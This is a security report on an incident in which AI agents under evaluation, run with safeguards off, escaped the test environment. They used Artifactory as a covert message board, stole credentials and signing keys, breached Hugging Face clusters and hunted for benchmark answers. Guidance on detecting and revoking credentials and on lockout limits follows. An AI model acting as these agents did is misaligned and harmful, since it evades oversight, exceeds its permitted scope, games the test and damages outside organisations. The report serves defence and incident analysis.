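In mid-2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, an academic benchmark of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. It turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. The AI agents it tested ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They escaped their test environment by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages, and looked for the benchmark's answers at Hugging Face.

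According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, many research workloads used the same Artifactory credential by design to install packages. In May, agents in separate runs discovered that they could also use it to leave files for each other. Without having to exploit any flaw, the agents came to use these files as a message board, where they exchanged requests and, later, stolen credentials.

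The shared credential probably made it harder to tell from Artifactory's records which workload had done what. It also prevented OpenAI from cancelling one workload's access without cutting off the others. On 26 June, agents used the shared credential and a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator rights, then created their own administrator accounts.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning the research network for open connections. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. Knowing which test was responsible may have made the activity look like a badly behaved experiment rather than an intrusion. About a month earlier, another internal team had seen an agent using the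 message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. A second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that somebody had administrator control of the server. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the end of 6 July they had also removed the shared credential from new workloads and brought a rebuilt server online. The incident response leaders did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

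The repair held for less than two days. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server and started a new message board. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the agents posted through a part of Artifactory that required no login. OpenAI was right to remove the shared credential, but removing it can't protect a server that lets anyone post without logging in.

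Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### One connector credential, several clusters

The agents entered Hugging Face partly with credentials that other people had left in public. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they gave write access, and posted them on the message board. Agents had already found a login for another company's storage service in an archive of leaked text, and used that account to store files and stolen credentials.

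Flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing software then let the agents run commands on its production servers. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. A commentary on that reconstruction, trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, argues that nearly every later step relied on credentials that Hugging Face's systems were built to accept, or on permissions those systems had already granted.

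The processing jobs could reach the metadata service, so an agent could take on the identity of the server it was running on. It used this identity to request tokens for the storage driver, the software that connects the cluster to its disks. The tokens were valid for 24 hours. More importantly, the driver's service account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no admission rule rejected pods with full access to the machine they ran on. The agents used this to take control of 11 nodes.

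The intruders also read a stored object that contained 136 keys. One was the credential for a connector, a program that links clusters to the tool Hugging Face uses to manage access to them. Hugging Face had issued a single connector credential for several clusters and put it in the Kubernetes group with unrestricted administrator rights. Someone who stole it from one cluster could therefore act as an administrator in another without breaking in again.

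Hatagale, of the security company SecureLayer7, reports that an agent had administrator rights on two clusters within one second of using the credential. OpenAI instead describes administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and says the agent created a privileged pod in another. The credential also let the agent list about 54 clusters and other Kubernetes destinations, but neither Hatagale nor OpenAI suggests that the agents controlled all of them. The escalation from one worker pod to administrator access across several clusters took under 13 hours.

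Another of the 136 keys was used to enroll new machines in Hugging Face's private network, which Tailscale supplies. The key was reusable, so the agents were able to enroll 181 machines with it. Tailscale found no flaw in its product and argues that Hugging Face did not need a long-lived key for this purpose. The agents also stole a signing key and made their own valid identity tokens.

Narrow permissions stopped some attempts. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets. Agents elsewhere got further because they could use the server's identity to obtain the storage driver's identity, which had much broader permissions. Agents also gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's private code and opened a request to merge an altered version,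 but none of their changes reached production.

### Why access returned on 19 July

On 13 July, agents broke into OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server through another flaw and stole the private key it used to sign login tokens. OpenAI did not notice at the time. Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data was affected.

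On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found the stolen key, along with code for using it, in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone could read without logging in. These agents ran on a different internal model from the agents that had stolen the key. They used the key to make a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted.

OpenAI's revocation on 5 July could not have prevented this, because it cancelled only existing credentials and the agents stole the signing key eight days later. With that key, the agents could get back in without leaving a program running on the server. The outside check on these events is limited, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covered only 26 June to 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

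OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the third alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after accounts associated with Artifactory made unusual requests to identity services. At 14:43, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from a central vault, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. After investigating, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

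The agents had credentials that the vault accepted, so it did not prevent this theft. According to Willison's summary, they had taken cloud credentials from a metadata service and exploited service accounts with excessive permissions, much as they had at Hugging Face. On the same day, agents used a known Linux flaw to take control of the machine that ran Artifactory, so stolen credentials account for only part of the access they gained.

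In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories the agents had used for messages, and shut down six pods. Later that day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped the companies realize they were investigating the same incident.

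### Which repairs would have limited the spread?

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and introduced stricter admission controls. Hatagale recommends going further by giving each cluster its own connector credential, with only the permissions that cluster needs.

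OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research container environment and started rebuilding the compromised cluster. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines and is restricting the outside addresses that research clusters can reach. It also now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff had let the evaluation continue.

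Nobody can be certain which of these repairs would have been enough. The agents combined stolen credentials with several software flaws, some previously unknown. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which did not advance the attack. Agents this persistent might have found a way around any single control. Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded actions to test defences, which could show whether a control blocks a particular step but not what the agents would have tried next.

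| Repair | What it would probably have limited | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Artifactory credential for each OpenAI workload | Difficulty in tracing and cancelling one workload's access | Messages posted without a login |
| Separate connector credential for each Hugging Face cluster | Immediate administrator access to a second cluster | The same attack repeated in each cluster |
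| Storage driver that can't create pods, with an admission rule against privileged ones | Control of nodes and access to their secrets | Damage within the first processing job |
| No access to the metadata service from jobs | The step from a job to its server's identity | Credentials already present in the job |
| One-hour tokens in place of 24-hour ones | Later use of copied tokens | Agents that reach the next credential within the hour |
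| Signing keys that can't leave their hardware | Reuse of the stolen key on 19 July | Misuse by an intruder who controls the issuing server |

Giving each cluster its own connector credential looks like the most direct way to limit an attack's spread between Hugging Face's clusters, because someone who stole one credential could use it to reach only one cluster. Hugging Face would also have to store the credentials separately. If it kept them all in the object that held the 136 keys, an agent that read that object would still get every credential. The clusters also couldn't share the same weaknesses, or an agent could repeat the storage driver attack in each one.

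The storage driver's permissions came earlier in the chain, so narrowing them might have kept the agents from reaching the connector credential. This change would also disrupt little, because a storage driver has little obvious need to create pods throughout a cluster. An admission rule against privileged pods would have been a second barrier if somebody granted the permission by mistake.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. The case supports least privilege more strongly than short lifetimes, because an agent that moves to a second cluster in one second can do so before even a short-lived token expires. Expiry would have mattered more for credentials that people had left in public, such as the 14 user tokens. A key that could enrol only one machine would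 have been much less useful to the agents than the one they used 181 times.

Naming a narrower audience in each token would not have helped much. As trackr.live explains, this restriction stops a thief from using one service's token at another, but the agents could request new tokens for the audience they wanted, and with a stolen signing key they could write in any audience themselves.

The signing keys would have been safer in hardware that signs tokens but never releases the key. Earlier agents could not have copied the key, so the agents of 19 July could not have picked it up. However, trackr.live warns that an intruder who controls the issuing server can still have the hardware sign whatever he likes. The developer therefore also needs a separate service in front of the hardware to check who each token is for, what it permits and how long it lasts.

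The case is weaker evidence of how AI agents use credentials in ordinary conditions, because OpenAI ran these agents without its usual safeguards. In preliminary tests afterwards, its production instructions and software reduced the agents' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. The agents were also looking for test answers, not model weights, so the case did not test the controls on weights described earlier.

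OpenAI's published plan is much more detailed about network isolation and monitoring than about credentials. It does not specify how long a research workload's credentials should last or how many workloads may share one. Network isolation would have made it harder for the agents to reach Hugging Face, but if jobs inside the isolated area shared a credential, a compromised job could still use it to impersonate the others.

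## How can a stolen credential be detected and cancelled?

A thief who logs in with a stolen credential passes the identity check, because the credential is genuine. A security team has to detect the theft by looking at where the login came from and what the account did next. It then has to cancel every credential the thief holds, which often includes more than the one first stolen.

### Signals in the login records

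Identity providers record the device, network address and time of each login. The simplest warning sign is a login from a device or place the account has never used before. A related test, *impossible travel*, calculates how fast a person would have to travel between the locations of two logins. If a researcher logs in from San Francisco and someone logs in to her account from Singapore 40 minutes later, one person could have made both logins only by travelling 13,600 kilometres at about 20,000 km/h, more than 20 times the speed of an airliner.

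Both tests raise false alarms. People buy new phones, and a VPN can make someone at her desk appear to be in another country. Thieves can evade the tests by renting a network address in the victim's city. A thief who copies a session token doesn't log in, so the team also has to check whether one session is in use from two addresses or two kinds of browser.

Unusual hours and volumes of activity are better signals for service accounts than for people. Most programs do the same few things every day, while people work late before deadlines and sometimes open hundreds of files for a good reason. The best signal for a service account is often a call to a function it has never used before. The storage driver at Hugging Face had no ordinary reason to create pods, so a rule that flagged its first attempt would have raised few false alarms.

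A signal of this kind exposed a serious credential theft in 2023, when intruders linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens for other organisations' email. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report, the State Department discovered the intrusion through a rule it had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on detailed logs that many Microsoft customers did not have at the time.

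A developer can also discover a theft by finding the leaked credential before anyone has misused it. Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 of them (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). Credentials also leak from exposed machines. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes attackers who found an internet-exposed cluster running Ray, a tool for spreading AI work over many computers. The cluster contained SSH keys, Kubernetes secrets and cloud keys.

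Finding a leaked key is a strong reason to cancel it, even if the logs show no misuse. The finder still has to reach an owner who will act. For example, xAI's leaked key kept working for almost two months after GitGuardian's warning.

### Why most alerts are false

Thefts are rare and logins are common, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts. Suppose that in one month a developer's systems record *n* legitimate logins and a thief makes *a* more. The detector flags a share *f* of the legitimate logins and a share *d* of the thief's. Then

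share of alerts that are true = (*d* × *a*) ÷ (*d* × *a* + *f* × *n*).

Take 3.6 million legitimate logins, which five training jobs of 1,000 servers each would produce if every server logged in once an hour. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 3,600 false alerts. If the thief makes ten logins and the detector catches nine, the share is

9 ÷ (9 + 3,600) = 0.25%.

Analysts would have to review about 400 false alerts for each true one. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing every alert would take about 600 hours a month, or roughly the work of four full-time analysts.

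A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose it keeps 80% of the true alerts and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves 7.2 true alerts on average and 36 false ones, so the share rises to

7.2 ÷ (7.2 + 36) = 17%.

The team now has about 43 alerts to check, which takes about seven hours. With the second signal, the team misses some of the thief's logins, but it needs to notice only one to begin an investigation.

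Two signals are often less independent than they look. An employee who travels with a new laptop sets off both the new-device and new-location alerts. If the second signal kept 10% of the false alerts instead of 1%, only 2% of the remaining alerts would be true. The example also assumes one theft a month. With one theft a year and the other original figures unchanged, 1.6% of the year's remaining alerts would be true.

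### Following an intruder between machines

Intruders often begin on a machine with little of value and use it to reach others, which is called *lateral movement*. Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) built *Hopper*, a detector that looks for this in ordinary login records. They tested it on 784 million successful logins between machines inside the file storage company Dropbox, recorded over 15 months.

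Flagging every unfamiliar login would not have worked. A detector that flagged every combination of user and machines with no recent history would have raised more than 24,000 alerts, even after the researchers had removed routine logins. Most of the flagged logins had harmless explanations, such as an on-call engineer repairing a server she rarely used or an employee returning from a long holiday.

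Hopper instead looks for a chain of logins that switches to another user's credentials and reaches a machine that the person who started the chain has not used recently, usually in the past 30 days. For example, an intruder on an engineer's laptop might log in to a server as the engineer, copy an administrator's credential there, and use it to enter a more sensitive machine. Each login can look normal by itself, but an employee seldom has a reason to make the whole chain.

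The records do not always show who made a login. If the engineer and the administrator had both logged in to the server within the past 24 hours, either of them could have made the next login from there. In such cases Hopper scores the chain on three measures:

- how rare the least common login before the switch is
- how rare the least common login after the switch is
- how seldom anyone has gone from the first machine to the last

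For each of the three measures, Hopper calculates the share of past chains that were less unusual, then multiplies the three shares. A chain that was more unusual than 99%, 98% and 95% of past chains would score 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.92. Hopper raises an alert if the score is at least as high as the lowest score on a list of the past month's most suspicious chains. A security team sets the length of the list according to how many alerts it has time to read.

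In the 13 months of test data, Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks, or 94.5%, and raised about nine false alerts a day. The best earlier system the researchers tried raised almost eight times as many false alerts to catch the same number of attacks. Nine of Hopper's 18 misses came from errors in the records, such as a laptop listed under the wrong owner. In the other nine, the attacker used only routes that a legitimate user had taken on at least three earlier days.

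These results are good but depend on simulated attacks. The researchers generated 326 of the 327 attacks, and Dropbox's red team, employees who attack their own company to test it, carried out the other. Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in the data. Hopper ranked the red team's attack as the most suspicious chain that day, but only the 45th most suspicious that month. If that had been the only attack in the 13 months, a team would have read 3,560 false alerts to find it.

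Much of Hopper's success also comes from filtering, which reduced the 714 million logins in the test period to 2.9 million. Hopper's false alarm rate on those was 0.12%. At that rate, the unfiltered logins would have produced about 2,200 false alerts a day.

Later researchers have often applied machine learning to the whole network of logins. King and Huang's *Euler* (2022), for example, trains a neural network on successive snapshots of that network and flags logins with a low predicted probability. Many such studies use Los Alamos National Laboratory's records of more than a billion authentication events over 58 days. Only 749 of those events came from a red team. A false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about a million false alerts on that data.

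By 2026 companies were also using language models to sort alerts. Hugging Face says its system uncovered the July intrusion by connecting several signals that pointed to the same compromise. However, the intruder had moved into several clusters over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It has not published a false alarm rate, so its system cannot be compared with Hopper.

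### Why research clusters are harder to model

A detector that learns what is normal works best when people do similar things each week, but researchers don't. One week a researcher may test small models on a few GPUs, and the next she may start a job on thousands and read data she has never opened. She may also leave an AI coding agent working under her account all night.

The volume of data transferred is a poor sign of a stolen credential, because legitimate jobs move huge files. A run that saves a 5-terabyte checkpoint every hour writes 120 terabytes a day. A thief who copied 1 terabyte of weights would add less than 1% to that traffic.

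Hopper would also need changes for use in a training cluster. It discards the most repetitive automated logins and, after the security team has approved a list, treats many uses of service accounts as harmless. That was sensible at Dropbox, where those accounts had narrow permissions. In a training cluster, programs make most of the logins and may be able to read checkpoints, so the same filter could hide the logins that matter most. Ho and colleagues also assume an intruder who moves between machines by hand, so their results are little evidence of how well Hopper would detect an AI agent that does so in seconds.

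Shared login nodes are another difficulty because Hopper would have to rely on its scores far more often. If 200 researchers have used a node in the past day, any of them could have made the next login from it. In the 2020 supercomputer thefts, the intruders logged in with real researchers' keys and moved between centres along routes that those researchers also used.

Some of the protections described earlier make detection harder. For example, a service account created for a single run has no history, so every function it calls is new. The security team can instead compare the account's activity with what its job is supposed to do. A training job should read one dataset and write to one folder, whichever experiment it is running.

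Rules based on the scheduler's records seem more promising than a model of each researcher's habits, because the rules can stay the same when the research changes. The scheduler records which jobs are running, who started them and which machines they occupy. A team could flag a login from one GPU node to another when no job is using both, or a checkpoint read by an account that has no job and no approved request. A large transfer to an address outside the cluster should also trigger an alert, even if the same amount of traffic within the cluster would be ordinary.

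### Canary credentials

A *canary credential* is a fake credential that a security team plants where a thief is likely to look, such as a cloud key in a settings file on a researcher's laptop or a password stored beside the real ones in a secrets vault. No program or employee needs it, so an attempt to log in with it almost always means that somebody has been reading files they should not.

Canaries avoid the base-rate problem because they have almost no legitimate use that could be mistaken for theft. Suppose a set of canaries catches half of all thefts and causes one false alarm a month. With one theft a month, a third of the alerts would be true, compared with 17% for the two ordinary signals in the earlier example. The team would have only one or two alerts a month to investigate.

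Most of the remaining false alarms come from curious employees and from software that searches for leaked keys and tests whether they work. A team can recognise its own scanners by keeping a private list of the canaries.

A canary key raises an alarm only if someone tries to use it, and a thief may recognise it without doing so. The public part of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) key encodes the number of the account it belongs to, so a thief can compare that number with the known accounts of canary suppliers without using the key. A developer can make this harder by creating its canaries in fresh accounts. Canaries don't protect weights if the thief goes straight to the checkpoint and ignores the keys nearby.

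Canary keys do work well against attackers who collect every key they can find. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), by a security researcher who writes as hrbrmstr, describes decoy servers holding settings files with canary AWS keys. Over six days in August and September 2026, one operator used six machines to take 53 keys. The operator tried the keys on the cheapest model in Amazon's Bedrock service within ten seconds of each theft. In at least one case the attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the decoys, so blocking the address that took the key would not have stopped it.

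Nobody can read an alert, decide what it means and cancel a key in ten seconds, so a developer that wants to respond that quickly has to let software cancel credentials without human approval. Automatic cancellation is reasonable after a canary alert, when the software can suspend the credentials stored on the same machine. It would be reckless with the first detector in the base-rate example, which would cut off about 400 legitimate logins for each one by a thief.

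Some companies also plant traps to draw attacking AI agents into useless work or make them reveal what they are trying to do. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested nine kinds of trap against seven models in 773 trials on AWS. Tracebit, which sells canaries, recommends using canaries and traps together because the canary raises the alarm and the trap gives the team more time to respond.

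### What Dragos found in two million prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the largest recent test of canaries, in which Dragos, an industrial security company, looked for thieves inside AI services. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts.

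Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so its use showed which prompt somebody had read. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the researchers could also trace the prompt's model, route and the privacy setting they had chosen.

Secrets planted in AI prompts exposed breaches at three companies that host models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. The earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew it had been breached until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, along with the couple of hundred AWS keys in them. The companies were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

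The canaries also gave information about the attackers. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos concluded that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. Keys sent to two different hosts turned up on a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both.

The attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more secrets, and tried to turn on AI models there. The attacker also tried to add new users, which would have allowed continued access to the accounts after their owner cancelled the stolen keys.

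Links were less reliable canaries than keys, because software can open a link for many reasons. Dragos found that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded to the findings by saying that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Opening links this way may breach a privacy promise, but it doesn't show that a thief was present.

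One link gave much stronger evidence that people had read a prompt. KBY Technologies reports that somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent it, and that people opened it on six devices within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so whoever posted the link must have had a stored copy.

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many hosts. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three of these hosts and was adapting the researchers' method for its own tests. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is not known whether these are the same three hosts that Dragos found.

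Three breaches is a minimum, because a thief who read the prompts but didn't use the keys would not have triggered an alert. The study is a reason for AI developers to plant canaries with suppliers as well as on their own machines. A company can't read its cloud provider's internal logs, but it can detect when someone uses a key that it stored only with that provider.

### Why a password reset can leave a thief logged in

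Changing a stolen password stops the thief from using it to log in. It may not end a session he has already started, because the session token may still work. It also doesn't affect keys that never depended on the password.

| What the thief has | Does a new password stop him? | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The password | Yes, for new logins | Change it |
| A copied session token | Not always | End the user's sessions in every service |
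| A security key registered in the victim's name | No, if it works without a password | Remove it from the account |
| A token for a connected application | Often not | Withdraw the application's access |
| An SSH key | No | Remove it from every machine and close open connections |
| A program's key | No | Cancel it at the service that issued it |
| A key that signs login tokens | No | Replace it and stop accepting the old one |
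| An account the thief created | No | Disable it |

Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites an attack on customers of Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft. Thieves took the tokens that let the chatbot into customers' Salesforce accounts and used them to enter the accounts directly. No employee's password was involved, so resetting employees' passwords would not have kept the thieves out.

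How quickly a developer can end a session depends on how the service checks tokens. Some services look up each token in a central list, so an administrator can cancel a token immediately by deleting it from the list. Others accept any token with a valid signature until it expires, without contacting the system that issued it. Access tokens from Microsoft's Entra ID, for example, last 60 to 90 minutes by default. Services that support a feature called continuous access evaluation can reject them sooner, usually within 15 minutes.

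### The order of response

The team should cancel open sessions first, because a thief with an open session can register a new device or create another key while the team is replacing the old ones. It should also suspend the account until everything has been replaced, or the thief could use the password to log back in. On a cluster, the team also has to close open SSH connections and check the job queue, because a job the thief submitted earlier may still run after he has lost access.

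Next the team should revoke every credential the thief could have read, including those with no record of misuse. Red Canary, a security company, recommends preparing procedures in advance for replacing credentials quickly.

Cancelling a stolen cloud key may not cancel the temporary credentials the thief has already obtained with it. On AWS, some of these can last up to 36 hours. An administrator can deny every request that uses a credential issued to a given role before a chosen time. This also cuts off training jobs that use the role until they request new credentials.

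If the thief could have copied a signing key, the team has to replace the key too, or he can make a new token after each cancellation. In a planned rotation, services accept both the old and new keys until tokens signed with the old one expire. After a theft, they have to reject the old key at once, so every user's token signed with it stops working at the same time. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft stopped manually rotating one group of signing keys in 2021 after a rotation caused a large outage. The key that intruders used in 2023 dated from 2016.

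The team then looks for accounts the intruder created. It can list every user, key, login device, connected application and permission added since the earliest sign of the intrusion, and ask the person named as the creator of each one to confirm it. It should ask by phone or in person, because the intruder may be reading the company's chat. An AI agent can leave records too long for people to read in time. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the records of the July intrusion and identify the credentials involved, and finished in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company.

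The team should restore normal access only after that. The researcher needs a clean machine before she receives new credentials, because any malware still on her laptop will steal those too. The team should also rebuild any servers the intruder controlled and compare checkpoints with earlier records of their contents, since someone with write access could have altered the checkpoints.

These steps overlap in practice, and a team may hesitate to begin before it knows how far the intruder has got. If it cancels one key of several, he learns that somebody has noticed him. For an account that can read weights, waiting is probably the worse risk. The time a thief has is roughly

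time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel + remaining life of any token that cannot be cancelled.

If a canary alert fires after one minute, the decision to cancel takes 15 minutes, cancelling takes five, and the token still works for an hour after that, the thief has 81 minutes. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying a 1-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes. Faster decisions alone would not prevent the theft, because the token's last hour accounts for most of the 81 minutes. For the response to come in time, tokens have to expire sooner and limits on outgoing data have to slow the copying.

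## When should failed logins lock an account?

*Lockout* blocks an account after failed logins, and *throttling* slows down further attempts. Both work against an attacker who is guessing passwords or codes at the login page, but not against a thief with a working credential, whose logins succeed. Both can also block or delay the account's owner, who sometimes mistypes and may need to log in while someone else is guessing.

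### Ways to limit guesses

A *fixed lockout* blocks an account after a set number of consecutive failed logins and keeps it blocked until somebody unlocks it. Raising the limit locks out fewer owners but gives attackers more guesses. In simulations reported in *DALock* (Blocki and Zhang, 2020), a limit of three failures locked 4% of accounts that nobody was attacking, while a limit of ten let an attacker into 1% of the accounts under attack.

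A *temporary lockout* ends by itself after a set time, such as 15 minutes. CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a NIST rule for government contractors, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because a permanent one would make it easy for someone else to keep the owner out of the account.

With *growing delays*, each failure lengthens the wait before the next attempt. *HOTP Algorithm* (M'Raihi et al., 2005), a standard for one-time codes, suggests a wait of 5 seconds after the first failure, 10 after the second, and so on. An example from MITRE, a US research organisation, has waits of 1, 3 and 30 minutes after 5, 10 and 20 wrong guesses. These waits add up to 34 minutes for an attacker who guesses wrong 20 times, but someone who mistypes once or twice hardly notices.

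The rule for clearing old failures matters as much as the delays. According to documentation quoted on AWS re:Post, Amazon's Cognito login service locks a user out for one second after five failures and doubles the wait with each further failure, up to about 15 minutes. The lockout clears after 15 minutes without a login attempt. If the failure count also resets, an attacker could make ten quick guesses, wait 15 minutes and repeat, making about 900 guesses a day.

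A service can also limit failures by network address, which leaves the owner free to log in from elsewhere. This is weak protection because attackers can use many addresses. *Domijn* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent 100 codes in quick succession to each of ten companies that sell Dutch domain names. Two companies limited failures per account. Three limited them per network address, and the researchers got in by changing addresses. The test detected no limit at the other five. Address limits can also block innocent people, since a whole office may share one address.

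The last approach is more lenient with devices the owner has used before. *Slow Down Online Guessing Attacks with Device Cookies*, by the web security nonprofit OWASP, describes one design. After a successful login, the service stores a signed token in the user's browser. Failures from that browser count only against its own token, while failures from all unknown browsers share one count. When the shared count reaches the limit, the service temporarily refuses every unknown browser, but the owner can still log in from their usual laptop. With a limit of ten failures an hour, an attacker gets 240 guesses a day however many machines he controls. Stealing a token would give him only another ten guesses an hour.

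### How likely is an attacker to guess a six-digit code?

Suppose an attacker has stolen a researcher's password and needs only the six-digit code from her authenticator app. If he makes *v* guesses and the login system accepts *s* different codes at any moment, his chance of success is

1 − (1 − *s* ÷ 1,000,000)^*v*.

The figures here assume that only one code is valid at a time. A temporary lockout that allows ten tries every 15 minutes permits 960 guesses a day. This gives an attacker about a 0.1% chance of success each day, which reaches 30% over a year. A hard cap of 100 failures reduces the total chance to 0.01%, however long the attacker keeps trying.

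| Limit on wrong codes | Guesses in a year | Chance of success in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten every 15 minutes | 350,400 | 30% |
| Wait grows by 5 seconds after each failure and never resets | 3,551 | 0.35% |
| 100 in a row, reset when the owner logs in each day | 36,135 | 3.5% |
| 100 in total, never reset | 100 | 0.01% |

The third row matters because limits usually apply to consecutive failures. An attacker who stops at 99 guesses and waits for the owner to log in can start again the next day.

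Real systems often accept more than one code at a time to allow for slow typing and inaccurate clocks. With three valid codes, the chance of a correct guess within a year rises from 30% to 65% under the 15-minute rule. Under the hard cap, it rises only to 0.03%.

The attacker is much more likely to succeed if he can get around the limit. If he used 290 network addresses, about as many as the agent that attacked Perplexity used, and each address was allowed ten tries every 15 minutes, his chance of success would be 24% in a single day.

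Microsoft made a similar mistake with login sessions. Hason (2025), in *Oasis Security Research Team Discovers Microsoft Azure MFA Bypass*, explains that Microsoft allowed ten wrong codes per session but did not limit how fast someone could open new sessions. It also accepted each code for about three minutes. The researchers had a 3% chance of guessing a code before it expired, so their chance of guessing at least one within 24 rounds, or about 70 minutes, was 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). The account's owner received no warning. In October 2024, 19 years after M'Raihi et al. required limits to apply across login sessions, Microsoft permanently fixed the flaw by adding a much stricter limit that lasts about half a day.

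### NIST's limit and two providers' defaults

Temoshok and colleagues allow at most 100 consecutive failures of one login method on one account. The login system must then disable that method, and the owner has to register it again before using it. The account stays open, so an owner with a second login method of suitable strength can still log in. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of someone guessing a six-digit code against the work of account recovery.

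Organisations may set a lower limit. They may also reduce the risk of locking out the owner by asking users to prove they are human, adding waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour, or considering the user's usual location and behaviour. NIST recommends ignoring earlier failures once the owner logs in, which permits the slow attack in the table's third row. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, closes another loophole by not letting a request for a new text-message code reset the count.

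Commercial defaults are stricter about passwords. Entra ID, the identity provider OpenAI uses, locks an account after ten failures, or three for US government customers, according to Microsoft. Okta, another large identity provider, also defaults to ten, and its *Configure a password policy* says customers can choose any limit up to 100. A US Defense Department guide to configuring Okta, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Okta Identity as a Service (IDaaS) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), sets the limit at three.

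| | Entra ID | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passwords before a lock | 10, or 3 for US government customers | 10 |
| Length of the lock | One minute at first, then longer | Until someone unlocks the account, unless the customer sets a time |
| Treatment of the owner's usual places or devices | Separate counts for familiar and unfamiliar locations | Known devices can keep working while unknown ones wait at least two hours |
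| Wrong codes | Strict limit lasting about half a day, as of 2024 | Five, then a five-minute lock on that method |

The code limit comes from Okta's *Failed Login Attempts Allowed Before an Account Is Locked Out* and applies to the company's newer login system. By itself, it would allow 1,440 guesses a day, which would give an attacker a 41% chance of success in a year if only one code is valid at a time. It doesn't cover approval prompts on a phone, for which NIST recommends a separate limit.

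### Locking out the owner

A hard cap of 100 wrong passwords lets anyone who knows a username block its owner's password by deliberately entering 100 wrong ones. Lowering the cap makes this easier, and raising it barely helps. Microsoft notes that an automated attack can quickly lock many accounts whether the threshold is 5 or 50. According to Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold*, the attacker may be able to lock every account in an organisation without access to its network.

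To lock out all 3,000 employees of a hypothetical AI developer, an attacker would have to enter 300,000 wrong passwords if accounts lock after 100 failed logins, or 30,000 if they lock after ten. At the peak rate of the agent that attacked Perplexity, this would take 81 minutes or 8 minutes, unless the login service blocked the attempts.

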